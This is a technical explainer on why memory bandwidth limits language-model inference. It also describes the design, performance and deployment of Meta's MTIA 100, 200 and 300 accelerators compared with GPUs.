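# Meta's MTIA chips and the custom AI accelerators of Google, Amazon and Microsoft

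## How AI inference works and why memory bandwidth limits it

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are hyperscalers, companies that run many very large data centres. They buy AI chips in large numbers and also design their own. Most of the chips they buy are GPUs (graphics processing units), the general-purpose parallel processors that Nvidia and AMD sell and on which most AI runs. A custom accelerator is an AI chip that a company designs for its own data centres, giving up some of a GPU's flexibility to suit its own workloads better. Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2025), in *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends*, list more than 120 commercial AI processors, cards and systems. They also note that generative models multiply a matrix by a single vector more often than older neural networks, which mostly multiplied matrices by matrices. Multiplying by a vector involves less arithmetic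 for each byte that the chip fetches from memory.

AI chips are used for training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, by running text through the model and adjusting the weights a little after each batch of examples. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, while inference takes two, a multiplication and an addition. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use that rule to estimate that training Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A single chip doing 4 quadrillion operations per second would need about fifty years, so developers train on thousands of chips at once for weeks. Inference costs continue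 after training ends and grow with every user and every answer. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, argue that these costs determine whether a model is economically viable.

### Prefill, decode and batching

A language model is a stack of layers, and Llama 3 70B has 80 of them. Each layer has an attention step, which adds information from earlier tokens to each token, and a feed-forward step, which holds most of the weights.

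Work on a request begins with prefill, in which the chip runs all the prompt's tokens through the model's layers together. In each layer, it computes a key and a value for every token, which are short lists of numbers. For each later token, the chip uses the keys to find which earlier tokens matter, then takes a weighted mixture of the values. It stores the keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, because it will use them again for every later token. At the end of prefill, the model produces the first token of its answer.

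Decode produces the remaining tokens, one per step. In each step, the chip runs the newest token through every layer, reading the whole KV cache and adding that token's keys and values to it, and then outputs the next token. Each step has to wait for the previous one, because it takes that step's output as its input. A 1,000-token answer takes about 1,000 passes through the model. The chip has to fetch the weights from memory again in each pass, because the processor die can hold only a small part of them.

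In prefill, the chip uses each weight it fetches for every token in the prompt, but in decode with a single user, it uses that weight for only one token. The difference is large enough that many operators run the two phases on separate servers and send the KV cache from the prefill servers to the decode servers. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia's research arm, reports that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek uses ten times as many machines for decode as for prefill.

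During decode, servers usually get more out of each memory read by batching requests from many users. The server generates one token for each request in the same step, so the requests share a single read of the weights. The number of requests processed together is the batch size.

### The two limits on a decode step

A decode step has two floors under its duration. The chip has to read the weights: for a model with P weights of w bytes each, and a memory bandwidth of β bytes per second,

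reading time = P × w ÷ β

The chip also has to do the arithmetic, two operations per weight for each of the b requests in the batch. With a peak of F operations per second,

arithmetic time = 2 × P × b ÷ F

Good software overlaps reading and arithmetic, so the step lasts at least as long as the longer of the two.

For example, a model with 70 billion one-byte weights might run on a chip with 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 4 PFLOPS of arithmetic (4 quadrillion operations per second) in that number format. With a single user, the chip must read all 70 GB of weights to generate each token. This takes 8.75 milliseconds, which limits output to about 114 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token is 140 billion operations, which take 0.035 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore busy only 0.4% of the time, and having ten times as many would not speed up generation.

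More users cost nothing at first. Reading time does not depend on b, so a second user shares the same 8.75 milliseconds, and so does a fiftieth, until the arithmetic has grown to take just as long. Setting the two times equal gives

b = F × w ÷ (2 × β)

which is 250 for this chip. P has dropped out of the formula, so the threshold depends on the chip and the number format and is the same for a small model as for a large one. At a batch of 250 the chip produces about 28,600 tokens per second in total, and each user still gets 114. Beyond 250, every further user slows down all the others. Prefill sits far beyond the threshold from the start: a 2,000-token prompt acts like a batch of 2,000 and needs at least 70 milliseconds of arithmetic against 8.75 of reading.

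Engineers often state the threshold as the number of operations a chip must perform per byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. For the chip in the example, it is 500. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) puts it at about 295 for Nvidia's H100 with 16-bit numbers, and *LatentMoE* (2026) gives 1,250 for a system built on Nvidia's later GB200. Single-user decode with one-byte weights performs only two operations per byte. Arithmetic speed has long been growing faster than memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson calculate that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

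These are minimum times, and real systems take much longer. Davies and colleagues add a third term to the longer of the two times to account for delays when chips wait for one another. *Inference Arithmetic*, an online explainer that works through a similar 70-billion-weight example, cites benchmarks in which real systems reach 20–50% of their theoretical peak throughput. The ratios are more reliable than the absolute speeds.

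A provider can run small batches, which give each user a fast answer at a high cost per token, or large batches, which serve more people more slowly at a lower cost per token. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off for popular models. The example so far leaves out the KV cache, which is the only reason that increasing the batch size to 250 appears to lower the cost per token without slowing responses.

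### What the KV cache does to the batch

The cache grows with every token of context. Its size per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value, and a head is one of several attention units that work side by side in a layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. With two-byte numbers, Singh gets 327,680 bytes per token, so a single conversation of 128,000 tokens takes 42 GB.

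Requests in a batch share the weights, but each has its own cache, and the chip reads all of these caches in every step. If every user in the worked example has 8,000 tokens of context and the cache uses one-byte numbers, each user adds 1.3 GB of reading per step. With one user, the step grows only from 8.75 to 8.9 milliseconds. With 250 users, the caches total 328 GB and the step takes about 50 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 10. Past roughly 1,800 tokens of context per user, reading each additional user's cache takes longer than doing that user's arithmetic, so arithmetic is not the limit at any batch size.

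Singh proves that with 16-bit numbers and 128,000 tokens of context, Llama 3 70B performs only 8.0 to 11.3 operations per byte of memory traffic, whatever the batch size. An Nvidia B200 needs 25 to 35 times as many to stay busy. For a single user, the chip reads more cache than weights once the context exceeds 427,000 tokens. That threshold falls to 13,400 tokens per request in a batch of 32 and 1,700 in a batch of 256. *HiKV* (2026) reports the same pattern, using an analysis tool on a model with 8 billion weights. At long context, the cache made up around 20% of memory traffic for one request and over 90% for a batch of 64.

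Memory capacity usually limits the batch size anyway. If the chip has 192 GB of memory, the weights leave room for 93 users with 8,000 tokens each. Reading all 192 GB takes 24 milliseconds, so each user gets about 42 tokens per second. The chip generates about 3,900 tokens per second in total, compared with the 28,600 estimated from the weights alone.

Model designers have responded by shrinking the cache. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, kept separate keys and values for every head and would need 618 GB for 128,000 tokens, by Patel and Singh's count. Llama 3 70B lets groups of heads share them and needs 43 GB. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by the model's developers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), reports that DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version that takes about 70 KB per token, against 516 KB for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Designers can also store the cache in fewer bits. The speed-up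 depends on batch size, which explains some of the disagreement between published figures. In Singh's calculation, going from 16 bits to 2 at 128,000 tokens makes a step 1.25 times as fast for a single user and 4.8 times as fast in a batch of 32. Using fewer bits also lowers quality, and with simple methods the loss grows quickly below 4 bits.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The worked example also assumes that every token uses every weight, but many recent models use only some of their weights for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward step consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3 as examples. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion per token.

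For a single user this is a clear gain. At one byte per weight the chip reads 37 GB per step, which takes 4.6 milliseconds at 8 TB/s, although all 671 GB must stay in memory, and that takes at least four chips of 192 GB. In a batch the gain shrinks, because different tokens go to different experts and the chip has to read every expert that any of them needs. If a layer has N experts, each token uses k of them, and the router spreads tokens evenly, the expected number of experts the chip reads is

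N × (1 − (1 − k/N)ᵇ)

Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, apply this formula to Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba with 128 experts per layer, 8 of them active for each token. A batch of sixteen tokens needs about 82 experts, so the chip reads about ten times as much expert data as it would for one token, whereas a conventional model would read the same weights in both cases. Real routers use some experts more often than others, which makes the increase a little smaller. Park, Jeun and colleagues (2026), in *SlimWise*, measured a later Qwen model with 256 experts and found that a batch of 64 read about 75% of the expert weights, compared with the 87% the formula predicts.

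The chip reads the weights of nearly all the experts but does little computation with each. Each expert processes only k/N of the tokens in the batch, so the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit rises by a factor of N/k. For a Qwen3 model on the chip in the worked example, it rises from 250 to 4,000. *MegaScale-Infer* (2025) gives a less extreme example, Mixtral 8x22B, which uses 2 of 8 experts. On an Nvidia A100, a batch of 156 would be enough to keep the arithmetic units fully busy with a conventional model, but with Mixtral each expert gets only 39 tokens and the units run at 25% of their capacity.

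Experiments support this theory by showing that decode can speed up without any increase in the chip's arithmetic power. When Park and colleagues removed experts from the model, decode throughput rose by up to about 50%, while prefill throughput changed by no more than a few percent. Oncescu and colleagues kept all the experts but steered tokens towards those the chip had to load anyway. At a batch size of 16, this cut the decode time of the expert layers by 39% in a model with 30 billion weights and by 15% in one with 235 billion, with no significant loss of accuracy.

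### Number formats

The w in the formulas depends on the chosen number format. BF16 is a 16-bit format that was the standard for AI for years. FP8 uses 8 bits, some for the number's scale (the exponent) and some for its digits. MX8 and MX4 use 8 and 4 bits per number, and each small block of numbers shares one scaling factor. Fewer bits mean less data to read, and chips can generally fit more arithmetic units for shorter numbers into the same area.

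If the example's 70 billion weights take 4 bits each, the chip reads 35 GB in 4.4 milliseconds, and a single user gets 229 tokens per second. If the chip also does 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 8-bit, the threshold stays at a batch of 250, because F doubles and w halves.

Using fewer bits per number reduces precision. According to Patel and Singh, the main difficulty is that in models above roughly 6.7 billion weights, a few of the intermediate values are often around a hundred times larger than the rest. A format coarse enough to cover these outliers rounds the ordinary values badly. The remedies include keeping the outliers in 16 bits and giving each group of numbers its own scale, so that an outlier affects the rounding only in its own group. Weights are easier to compress than intermediate values, and several methods reduce them to 3 or 4 bits with little loss. If the hardware doesn't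 support the format and must convert 4-bit weights to 16 bits before multiplying them, the chip reads less data but does the arithmetic no faster.

### HBM, cheaper memory and SRAM

Almost all data-centre AI chips get their bandwidth from HBM (high-bandwidth memory), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor in the same package. The short distance allows thousands of connections. Servers otherwise use DDR memory, which comes in modules on the circuit board, and phones and laptops use LPDDR, a low-power version. All three are forms of DRAM. Ma and Patterson give rough figures for one unit of each, and the last two columns scale these up to the 8 TB/s of the worked example.

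| Memory | Capacity per unit | Bandwidth per unit | Power per unit | Units for 8 TB/s | Power for 8 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 40 W | 5 | 200 W |
| DDR5 module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 12 W | 157 | about 1,900 W |
| LPDDR5 module | 16 GB | 51 GB/s | 3 W | 157 | about 470 W |

Nobody can fit 157 modules around one processor, so a chip for language-model decode needs HBM almost regardless of price. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) calls HBM bandwidth the most important factor in generative inference. Ma and Patterson report that HBM cost 1.35 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. For the older DDR4, both costs fell by about half between 2022 and 2025. All types of memory became more expensive in 2026 as demand surged, but Ma and Patterson expect the costs of HBM and DDR to keep diverging in the long run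 because taller HBM stacks are harder to make.

Moving data also takes energy. Patel and Singh cite 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from off-chip DRAM, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on them. Those figures are for an old manufacturing process and ordinary DRAM. The HBM4 row in the table works out to about 195 picojoules per 64 bits, which is much lower but still far more than the arithmetic uses.

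SRAM, the memory on the processor die, is faster than any of these, but it takes up a lot of silicon. Davies and colleagues model an SRAM-only chip with 117 TB/s of bandwidth and 512 MB of capacity. Storing the example's 70 GB would take 137 such chips, not counting any user's cache. Ma and Patterson recount that the chip companies Cerebras and Groq started with SRAM-only designs and later had to add external DRAM. SRAM-only designs can serve one user extremely fast, but Davies and colleagues find that DRAM-based systems produce more tokens per dollar and per watt.

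### The scale-up domain

A model that does not fit on one chip has to run on several, which also adds their bandwidths together. If eight chips each hold an eighth of every layer, they read their shares at the same time, and the reading takes an eighth as long. But the chips must combine their partial results after each part of a layer, and they all wait until that is done. Ordinary data-centre networks are too slow for this. A scale-up domain is a group of accelerators with links fast enough for them to work on one model almost as a single machine.

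The time chips spend waiting for each other also limits speed. In the model of Davies and colleagues, Llama 3 70B at a short context reaches 486 tokens per second for a single user on 8 chips with 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth each, about 1,200 on 32, and about 2,100 on 128. Sixteen times as many chips therefore give a little over four times the speed. Under their assumptions, reading the weights on 128 chips takes about 0.14 milliseconds per token, while synchronisation takes 0.36 milliseconds, with three rounds in each of 80 layers at 1.5 microseconds a round. Ma and Patterson likewise argue that a link's delay matters more than its bandwidth during decode, because the messages are small and frequent.

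For mixture-of-experts models, the speed of the links between chips and the number of chips they connect also matter. Operators place different experts on different chips, and every token must be sent to its experts and back in every layer. DeepSeek, for example, spread the 256 experts of DeepSeek-V3 over 320 GPUs for decode, with spare copies of the busiest. Zhao and colleagues calculate how communication alone limits decode speed when each device handles 32 tokens at a time. Over a conventional network at 50 GB/s per device, the limit is 67 tokens per second per user. Over the 900 GB/s links of a 72-GPU scale-up domain, it is about 1,200. Both figures are theoretical, and long contexts would lower the speeds in practice, but the limit rises in proportion to link speed. A 72-chip domain and an 8-chip domain can therefore perform very differently on such a model even when their chips are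 identical.

### Total cost of ownership

An operator that buys hundreds of thousands of chips has to weigh their speed against their cost. The usual measure of cost is total cost of ownership (TCO), which is the purchase price of the hardware plus the cost of power, cooling, space and upkeep over its life. Ma and Patterson recommend judging AI hardware by realistic performance per unit of TCO, with power as a separate measure because many data centres run out of electricity before money or floor space.

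Suppose the chip in the worked example has a TCO of $3 an hour. When it decodes for 93 users with 8,000 tokens of context each, it produces about 14 million tokens an hour, at 22 cents per million. With one such user, it produces about 400,000 an hour, at $7.40 per million. More bandwidth would lower both costs per token, and more memory would lower the 93-user cost by making room for more users. More arithmetic capacity would lower neither and would raise the chip's purchase price. A chip with modest peak PFLOPS can therefore be cheaper for decode but more expensive for training or prefill.

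### Recommendation models

Ranking and recommendation models choose which posts, videos and advertisements a user sees. They became a large-scale business before chatbots did, and they strain different parts of the hardware.

A recommendation model receives a description of a user and a candidate item, made up mostly of IDs, such as those of an account, a page, or two hundred recently watched videos. For each kind of ID, it keeps an embedding table with one row of numbers per account, page or video. The model looks up the relevant rows, adds up those of the same kind, combines the sums, and passes the result through a fairly small stack of feed-forward layers. The output is a probability, for instance that the user will watch the video to the end. The service repeats this for hundreds or thousands of candidates and shows the ones with the best scores.

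A table with a billion rows of 128 two-byte numbers fills 256 GB. A request that looks up 1,000 of those rows reads 256 KB, a millionth of the table, and performs about one addition for every two bytes, which is even less arithmetic per byte than single-user decode. At 8 TB/s, reading 256 KB would take only 32 billionths of a second. The difficulty is that the rows are scattered across memory, so the chip makes a thousand small reads, where decode makes a few enormous ones. Ma and Patterson list the same delay, 10 to 100 nanoseconds, for HBM, DDR and LPDDR, so HBM has no real advantage for a single read.

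Ranking also has strict latency limits. It gets only part of the time a page takes to load, so the server cannot wait long to collect requests into a large batch. It can still batch the many candidates for one user, which share that user's part of the input.

A good chip for this job can therefore be quite different from a good chip for decode. It needs a lot of memory, but that memory can be cheap. A large SRAM helps because popular items recur often and the feed-forward weights may fit entirely on the die. The chip can do without most of the HBM and much of the arithmetic hardware that make a high-end GPU expensive.

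## Meta's chips for ranking and recommendation: MTIA 100, 200 and 300

Meta designed its first three AI chips for ranking and recommendation models. These models still made up most of its inference work in 2025, according to *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip*, a paper Meta's engineers presented that June at the computer architecture conference ISCA. MTIA stands for Meta Training and Inference Accelerator. Meta originally called the first two chips MTIA 1 and MTIA 2i, but had renamed them MTIA 100 and MTIA 200 by the time it announced its newer generations in March 2026.

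### MTIA 100 and why Meta made little use of it

Meta ran its recommendation models on other companies' chips before it had its own. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reports that Meta relied heavily for a time on Intel's NNP-I, a small inference accelerator, and then moved quickly to GPUs. In a post introducing its own chip, Meta (2023) said that GPUs were not always efficient enough for these models at the scale it needed.

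Meta began designing MTIA 100 in 2020. Slides from Meta compare MTIA 100 with the inference chip that preceded it. With 16-bit numbers, the older chip performed 4 to 6 trillion operations per second on 12 watts, and MTIA 100 performed 51.2 trillion on 25 watts, which is four to six times as many per watt. With 8-bit numbers, MTIA 100 performed only about 10% to 65% more operations per watt.

Meta planned a full rollout for 2022. Joshi's *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders* reports that by then the chip looked less viable and the company decided not to use it widely. This was probably because the models kept getting larger and the chip could read only 176 GB per second from its main memory. SemiAnalysis suspected that the GPUs in Meta's published comparison belonged to Nvidia's older Ampere generation, and judged that newer Nvidia chips did more work per watt on most of the workloads. According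 to its data, Meta was then the largest buyer of Nvidia's H100.

The project still produced software that Meta needed. Meta's engineers write their models in PyTorch, a programming framework, and SemiAnalysis describes MTIA 100 mainly as a way for Meta to learn to run PyTorch programs on its own chip. Coburn and colleagues call the chip experimental.

### The design of MTIA 200

MTIA 200 has roughly three times the performance of MTIA 100 on a die only 13% larger. It arrived in Meta's data centres in the first half of 2024, according to slides that Meta (2024) showed at Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers. The specifications below come from Coburn and colleagues.

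| | MTIA 100 | MTIA 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 7 nm | 5 nm |
| Clock frequency | 0.8 GHz | 1.35 GHz |
| Maximum power | 35 W | 85 W |
| 16-bit operations per second | 51.2 trillion | 177 trillion |
| 8-bit operations per second | 102.4 trillion | 354 trillion |
| Shared SRAM | 128 MB at 0.8 TB/s | 256 MB at 2.7 TB/s |
| LPDDR5 memory | 32–64 GB at 176 GB/s | 64–128 GB at 204.8 GB/s |

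The chip has 64 processing elements in an eight-by-eight grid. Each element contains two small general-purpose cores, 384 KB of its own memory, and several specialized units. To multiply two matrices, a core issues a series of commands. One unit fetches blocks of both matrices into the element's memory, a second multiplies them, and a third adds up the partial results and can pass them to a neighbouring element. A fourth unit applies functions other than matrix multiplication. The units work in parallel, so the first can fetch the next block while the second multiplies the current one.

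Meta saved money and power by using LPDDR instead of HBM, but LPDDR is very slow relative to the chip's arithmetic speed. To keep its multipliers busy with 16-bit numbers, MTIA 200 has to perform about 860 operations for each byte it reads from LPDDR, compared with about 295 for an H100 reading from HBM. It needs only about 66 for each byte it reads from its shared SRAM, so it performs well only when most of its data is there.

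Recommendation models suit this design. Embedding tables account for about 90% of their size, but popular rows recur so often that SRAM supplies 40–60% of the rows the chip reads. SRAM also supplies over 95% of the data for the feed-forward layers.

Reaching such rates requires tuning the batch size. With a larger batch, the chip applies each weight it reads to more inputs, but it also produces more intermediate results. Once these no longer fit in SRAM, the chip has to move them to and from memory that is 13 times slower. Meta's software tries several batch sizes on recorded traffic and keeps the fastest. It also divides the SRAM, in steps of 32 MB, between a reserved area for intermediate results and a cache that holds mostly weights.

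Meta's services choose what to show in stages, and the stages need different amounts of computation. A retrieval model cuts millions of candidates to between 10,000 and 100,000, using 1 to 10 million operations per candidate. An early-stage model cuts these to a few hundred, and a late-stage model ranks those using 200 million to 2 billion operations per candidate. Coburn and colleagues find that smaller chips suit this range of models, because a small model can leave most of a large GPU idle.

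Two features of MTIA 200 went largely unused. The chip can skip half of the weights in a matrix if they are zero, which doubles its peak speed. But the largest matrices in Meta's models have too few weights near zero, and removing others made the predictions worse. The chip can also convert numbers to 8 bits as it runs. This sped up large matrices by about 1.6 times, but the gain across a whole model was often only a few percent, and engineers had to check each model's accuracy, so most models stayed at 16 bits.

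This makes the advertised peak a poor guide to the chip's real speed. The Next Platform's *With MTIA v2 Chip, Meta Can Do AI Inference, But Not Training* gives a peak of just under 50 PFLOPS for a rack of 72 chips, assuming 8-bit numbers and half the weights skipped. With 16-bit numbers and no skipping, the same rack peaks at about 12.7 PFLOPS.

### MTIA 200 compared with GPUs

A server holds 24 MTIA 200 chips and two CPUs. Coburn and colleagues report that this server matches the total performance of Meta's production server with eight GPUs, so three of the chips roughly match one GPU. For the models Meta had moved to the chip, the total cost of ownership was 44% lower on average than on GPUs.

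Meta compared MTIA 200 with GPUs in A/B tests, splitting live traffic between two versions of the same trained model, one prepared for each type of chip. Both versions ran on servers in the same data-centre regions, so they received similar requests. Engineers compared advertising revenue, response times, error rates and prediction accuracy, and concluded that MTIA 200 met its response-time targets and matched the GPUs' prediction quality.

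The chip's advantage was larger in live service than in tests that replayed recorded traffic, with performance per TCO and per watt 5% to 90% higher. Coburn and colleagues attribute part of the difference to chip size. Meta has to reserve capacity for peak demand, and at quieter times a large, half-idle GPU wastes more than a small chip does.

The paper also gives results for nine production models, labeled LC for low complexity and HC for high complexity. The last two columns are multiples of the GPU baseline.

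| Model | Million operations per candidate | Performance per TCO | Performance per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC1 | 15 | 2.02 | 1.21 |
| LC2 | 50 | 1.52 | 0.91 |
| LC3 | 57 | 1.53 | 0.90 |
| LC4 | 91 | 1.68 | 1.01 |
| LC5 | 105 | 2.10 | 1.20 |
| HC1 | 480 | 1.80 | 1.06 |
| HC2 | 600 | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| HC3 | 940 | 1.70 | 1.02 |
| HC4 | 1,000 | 1.38 | 0.83 |

The simple average of the performance-per-TCO figures is 1.67, or about 40% lower TCO for the same work. The 44% figure corresponds to 1.79, so it probably covers a different set of models or gives more weight to models that run on the most chips.

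Performance per watt averages 0.99 times that of the GPUs, so the chip used about as much electricity for the same work. For each of the nine models, relative performance per TCO is about 1.7 times relative performance per watt, so an MTIA server costs around 40% less to own per watt than a GPU server. The savings therefore come from cheaper hardware, and a company limited by electricity rather than budget would have gained almost nothing. Coburn and colleagues say that GPUs are harder to beat on power because their makers have had much longer to optimise it.

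Complexity explains only part of the variation between models. HC1 does well because it needs little memory and can run at a batch size of 2,000, and because its contribution to revenue led Meta to spend more time tuning it. HC2 does worst partly because it puts extra work on the server's CPUs.

All of these figures are Meta's measurements of its own chip. Coburn and colleagues don't name the baseline GPU or break down the TCO, so outsiders cannot tell how the chip would compare with the newest Nvidia hardware of the time. They do report unfavourable results, such as four models that had worse performance per watt on Meta's chip than on GPUs, and they based the comparison on the models and traffic that Meta serves.

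XPU.pub (2026), an analyst's site, wrote that limited deployment had made Meta's MTIA programme look like a vanity project. Meta says it has deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips. At a ratio of three MTIA 200s to one GPU, 100,000 MTIA 200s do the work of about 33,000 GPUs.

### Moving one model to the chip

Coburn and colleagues follow one model from its first test on MTIA 200 to its launch eight months later. It is among Meta's five most important recommendation models and brings in a significant share of advertising revenue. In the first test, its performance per TCO was 50% of the GPU baseline, so using the new chip would have doubled Meta's costs. At launch it was 180%, with performance per watt 2% above the baseline. (The model appears to be HC3 in the table, where the figure is 1.7.)

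During those months, other engineers constantly revised the model to improve its predictions, and the arithmetic per candidate rose from 140 million operations to 940 million. The team moving the model to MTIA 200 had to keep up with these revisions while making several kinds of improvement.

One change was to combine small operations. The model had hundreds of normalisation layers, which rescale intermediate values, and starting each one separately took time, so the team made the chip run many of them together. It also merged several feed-forward layers that used the same input, so that the chip had less data to store in SRAM.

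The team also rejected a model change that would have tripled the amount of embedding data entering the main part of the network. The intermediate results would no longer have fitted in SRAM, and throughput fell by 90% in tests. Instead, the engineers added two layers, which improved prediction quality by a similar amount and needed more arithmetic but little extra memory.

The team also raised throughput by 17% by delaying a copying step. To score many advertisements for one user, the software used to begin by copying the user's data once for each advertisement. After a revision, the early layers needed only the user's data, so the copying could happen later.

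The last improvement was to merge two embedding lookup jobs into one. Each request needed embedding lookups, followed by a job that combined the results. The chip sometimes began the next request's lookups before it had finished combining the current request's results, which delayed the current request. The merge made this less common. Afterward, 99% of requests finished within 86 milliseconds, compared with 99 milliseconds before. The limit was 100 milliseconds, so Meta could use the spare time to send more requests to each chip.

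Meta could justify months of work on this model because it runs on so many chips. Coburn and colleagues say manual tuning is impractical for Meta's many smaller models, and they describe automating it as an unsolved problem. GPUs have more mature software, and most existing models already suit them.

### Memory errors and other faults

Memory chips occasionally flip a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Servers normally guard against this with error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair errors. The LPDDR memory in MTIA 200 has no ECC of its own, so the main chip has to correct errors itself, which takes time and bandwidth. When Meta designed the chip, it didn't know how often LPDDR failed in large data centres. It kept open the option of running without ECC, reasoning that a recommendation is a statistical guess and might tolerate an occasional wrong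 bit.

Meta then checked 1,700 servers and found memory errors on 24% of them (about 400), usually on a single card in each. Engineers flipped bits in running models to see how much harm such errors did. A flipped bit in an embedding row, in the index used to look up a row, or in certain positions of a weight could corrupt the output or make it meaningless.

Meta tried several alternatives to turning on ECC for all memory, which reduces throughput by 10–15%. Protecting only the most sensitive parts of memory was hard to do without losing speed or safety. Checking the data in software was too slow. The teams running Meta's products could spot large anomalies, such as a drop in advertising revenue, but the number of errors would have overwhelmed them. Meta therefore turned on ECC for all memory and accepted the lower throughput, which the comparisons with GPUs already take into account.

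Tests on about 3,000 chips showed that they could run at 1.35 GHz instead of the 1.1 GHz specified in the design. The higher clock speed raised throughput by 5–20%. After six months of use, Meta cut the power it reserved for each rack by nearly 40%, because the chips drew much less than early tests had suggested.

In 2024 Meta's engineers found a design flaw that made some servers lose contact with a chip under heavy load. The chip's control core was waiting for data from the server's memory, the data was stuck behind earlier transfers, and those transfers were waiting for the control core. The flaw affected about 0.1% of production servers running certain models. Meta fixed it with a software update that moved the data into the chip's SRAM. It released 23 such updates across its servers that year, compared with the one or two a year it could deploy for GPUs from outside suppliers.

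### Why MTIA 200 fails at language models

Coburn and colleagues tested MTIA 200 on Llama2-7B, a Meta language model with 7 billion weights. They required the first token within 600 milliseconds and each later token within 60 milliseconds. The chip met the limit for the first token (prefill) but not the limit for later tokens (decode).

Memory bandwidth explains the difference. The weights take up about 14 GB in 16-bit format, far more than the 256 MB of SRAM, so the chip has to read them from LPDDR for every new token. At 204.8 GB/s, this takes about 68 milliseconds, which is over the limit even before counting the KV cache or any delays. Prefill depends mainly on arithmetic speed, and at its 16-bit peak the chip could process about 7,500 tokens in 600 milliseconds.

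With 8-bit weights the reading time would fall to about 34 milliseconds, so a model of this size might just be practical. Larger models would not be practical on this chip. Llama 3 70B, for example, has 140 GB of 16-bit weights, more than one chip can hold, and reading them at this speed would take almost 0.7 seconds per token. MTIA 200 also lacks the fast links needed to split a model across chips. Its chips communicate at up to 32 GB/s over PCIe, the standard connection between a server's processors and its add-in cards. Coburn and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B and again found that prefill speed was acceptable but decode was slow. They note that Meta designed the chip before ChatGPT made language models a large part of the company's business.

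### MTIA 300, a chip for training

Meta designed MTIA 300 to train recommendation models, which depends heavily on communication between chips. Embedding tables can hold over 99% of such a model's parameters, according to *MTIA 300*, an August 2026 post on Meta's engineering blog (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026). Training divides these tables among up to hundreds of accelerators, each of which has its own copy of the other layers and its own share of the training examples.

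The accelerators then have to exchange data in every round of training, using operations called collectives. In AllToAll, they send one another the embedding rows that each needs for its examples. After processing those examples, they use AllReduce to add up the changes each has calculated for the shared layers, so that all copies stay the same. In AllGather, each accelerator collects a piece of data from every other one.

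MTIA 300 has 216 GB of HBM instead of the LPDDR used in the earlier chips. ServeTheHome's *Meta’s MTIA Custom AI Silicon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists 72 processing elements on a compute die made with a 3 nm process. Meta's figures for the successor chip imply that MTIA 300 has a memory bandwidth of about 6 TB/s, about 30 times that of MTIA 200.

MTIA 300 has twelve network interfaces in the same package as the processor, on two chiplets, whereas most GPU servers use separate network cards. Each interface carries 800 gigabits (100 GB) per second. Meta's initial racks use ten interfaces per chip and leave two spare. Eight connect the chip to the other 15 in its rack, which together form a scale-up domain, and two connect it to other racks. All twelve are the same type, so Meta can change this division by rewiring the network.

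The chip also has sixteen message engines, which carry out collectives without using the processing elements. On a GPU, the cores that do the model's arithmetic usually run the communication software too, so the two jobs slow each other down. Each message engine has a small processor, a connection to the network interfaces, and a circuit that adds incoming numbers to those already in memory. Together, the engines can add numbers at 2.8 TB/s, more than twice as fast as the network can deliver them.

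The Hoot Collective Communication Library (HCCL) controls the message engines, as Bland, Antunes and colleagues (2026) describe in *HCCL*. Before a collective starts, the server's CPU plans every transfer and addition, and the order in which they must happen, then copies the plan into the chip's HBM. A control core on the chip waits until the data is ready, then hands parts of the plan to the message engines, which run them without further help from the CPU.

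The engines can also start a transfer faster than usual. Normally a processor writes a request in memory and alerts the network interface, which then fetches the request. On MTIA 300 the engine writes the request directly into the interface, which saves about 800 nanoseconds. But the interface then needs its own memory for waiting requests, which limits how many connections it can keep open. Bland and colleagues say that Meta's workloads stay well below the limit.

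### Measurements of MTIA 300

Bland and colleagues tested HCCL mainly with artificial workloads. They also cite GPU comparisons from *MTIA-3*, Meta's ISCA 2026 paper on the chip. The August post adds a result from a production model, and ServeTheHome reported further figures from Meta's talk at Hot Chips 2026.

| Source | Workload | MTIA chips | GPU baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland and colleagues | Collectives within one rack | up to 16 | none | up to 940 GB/s per chip |
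| Bland and colleagues | AllGather across eight racks | 128 | none | 838 GB/s per chip |
| Bland and colleagues | Large matrix multiplication during collectives | 16 | none | arithmetic about 0.5% slower at most |
| ISCA 2026 paper, cited in the HCCL paper | Collectives of different sizes | various | Nvidia H100 | faster with 16 or more chips or messages over 16 MB, generally slower with small messages |
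| Meta, August 2026 post | Production recommendation model with 150 billion parameters | 40 | "equivalent GPU cluster", type not named | communication 3.9 times as fast |
| ServeTheHome, on the Hot Chips talk | Forward and backward passes of recommendation models | not given | type not named | over 1.8 times as fast |

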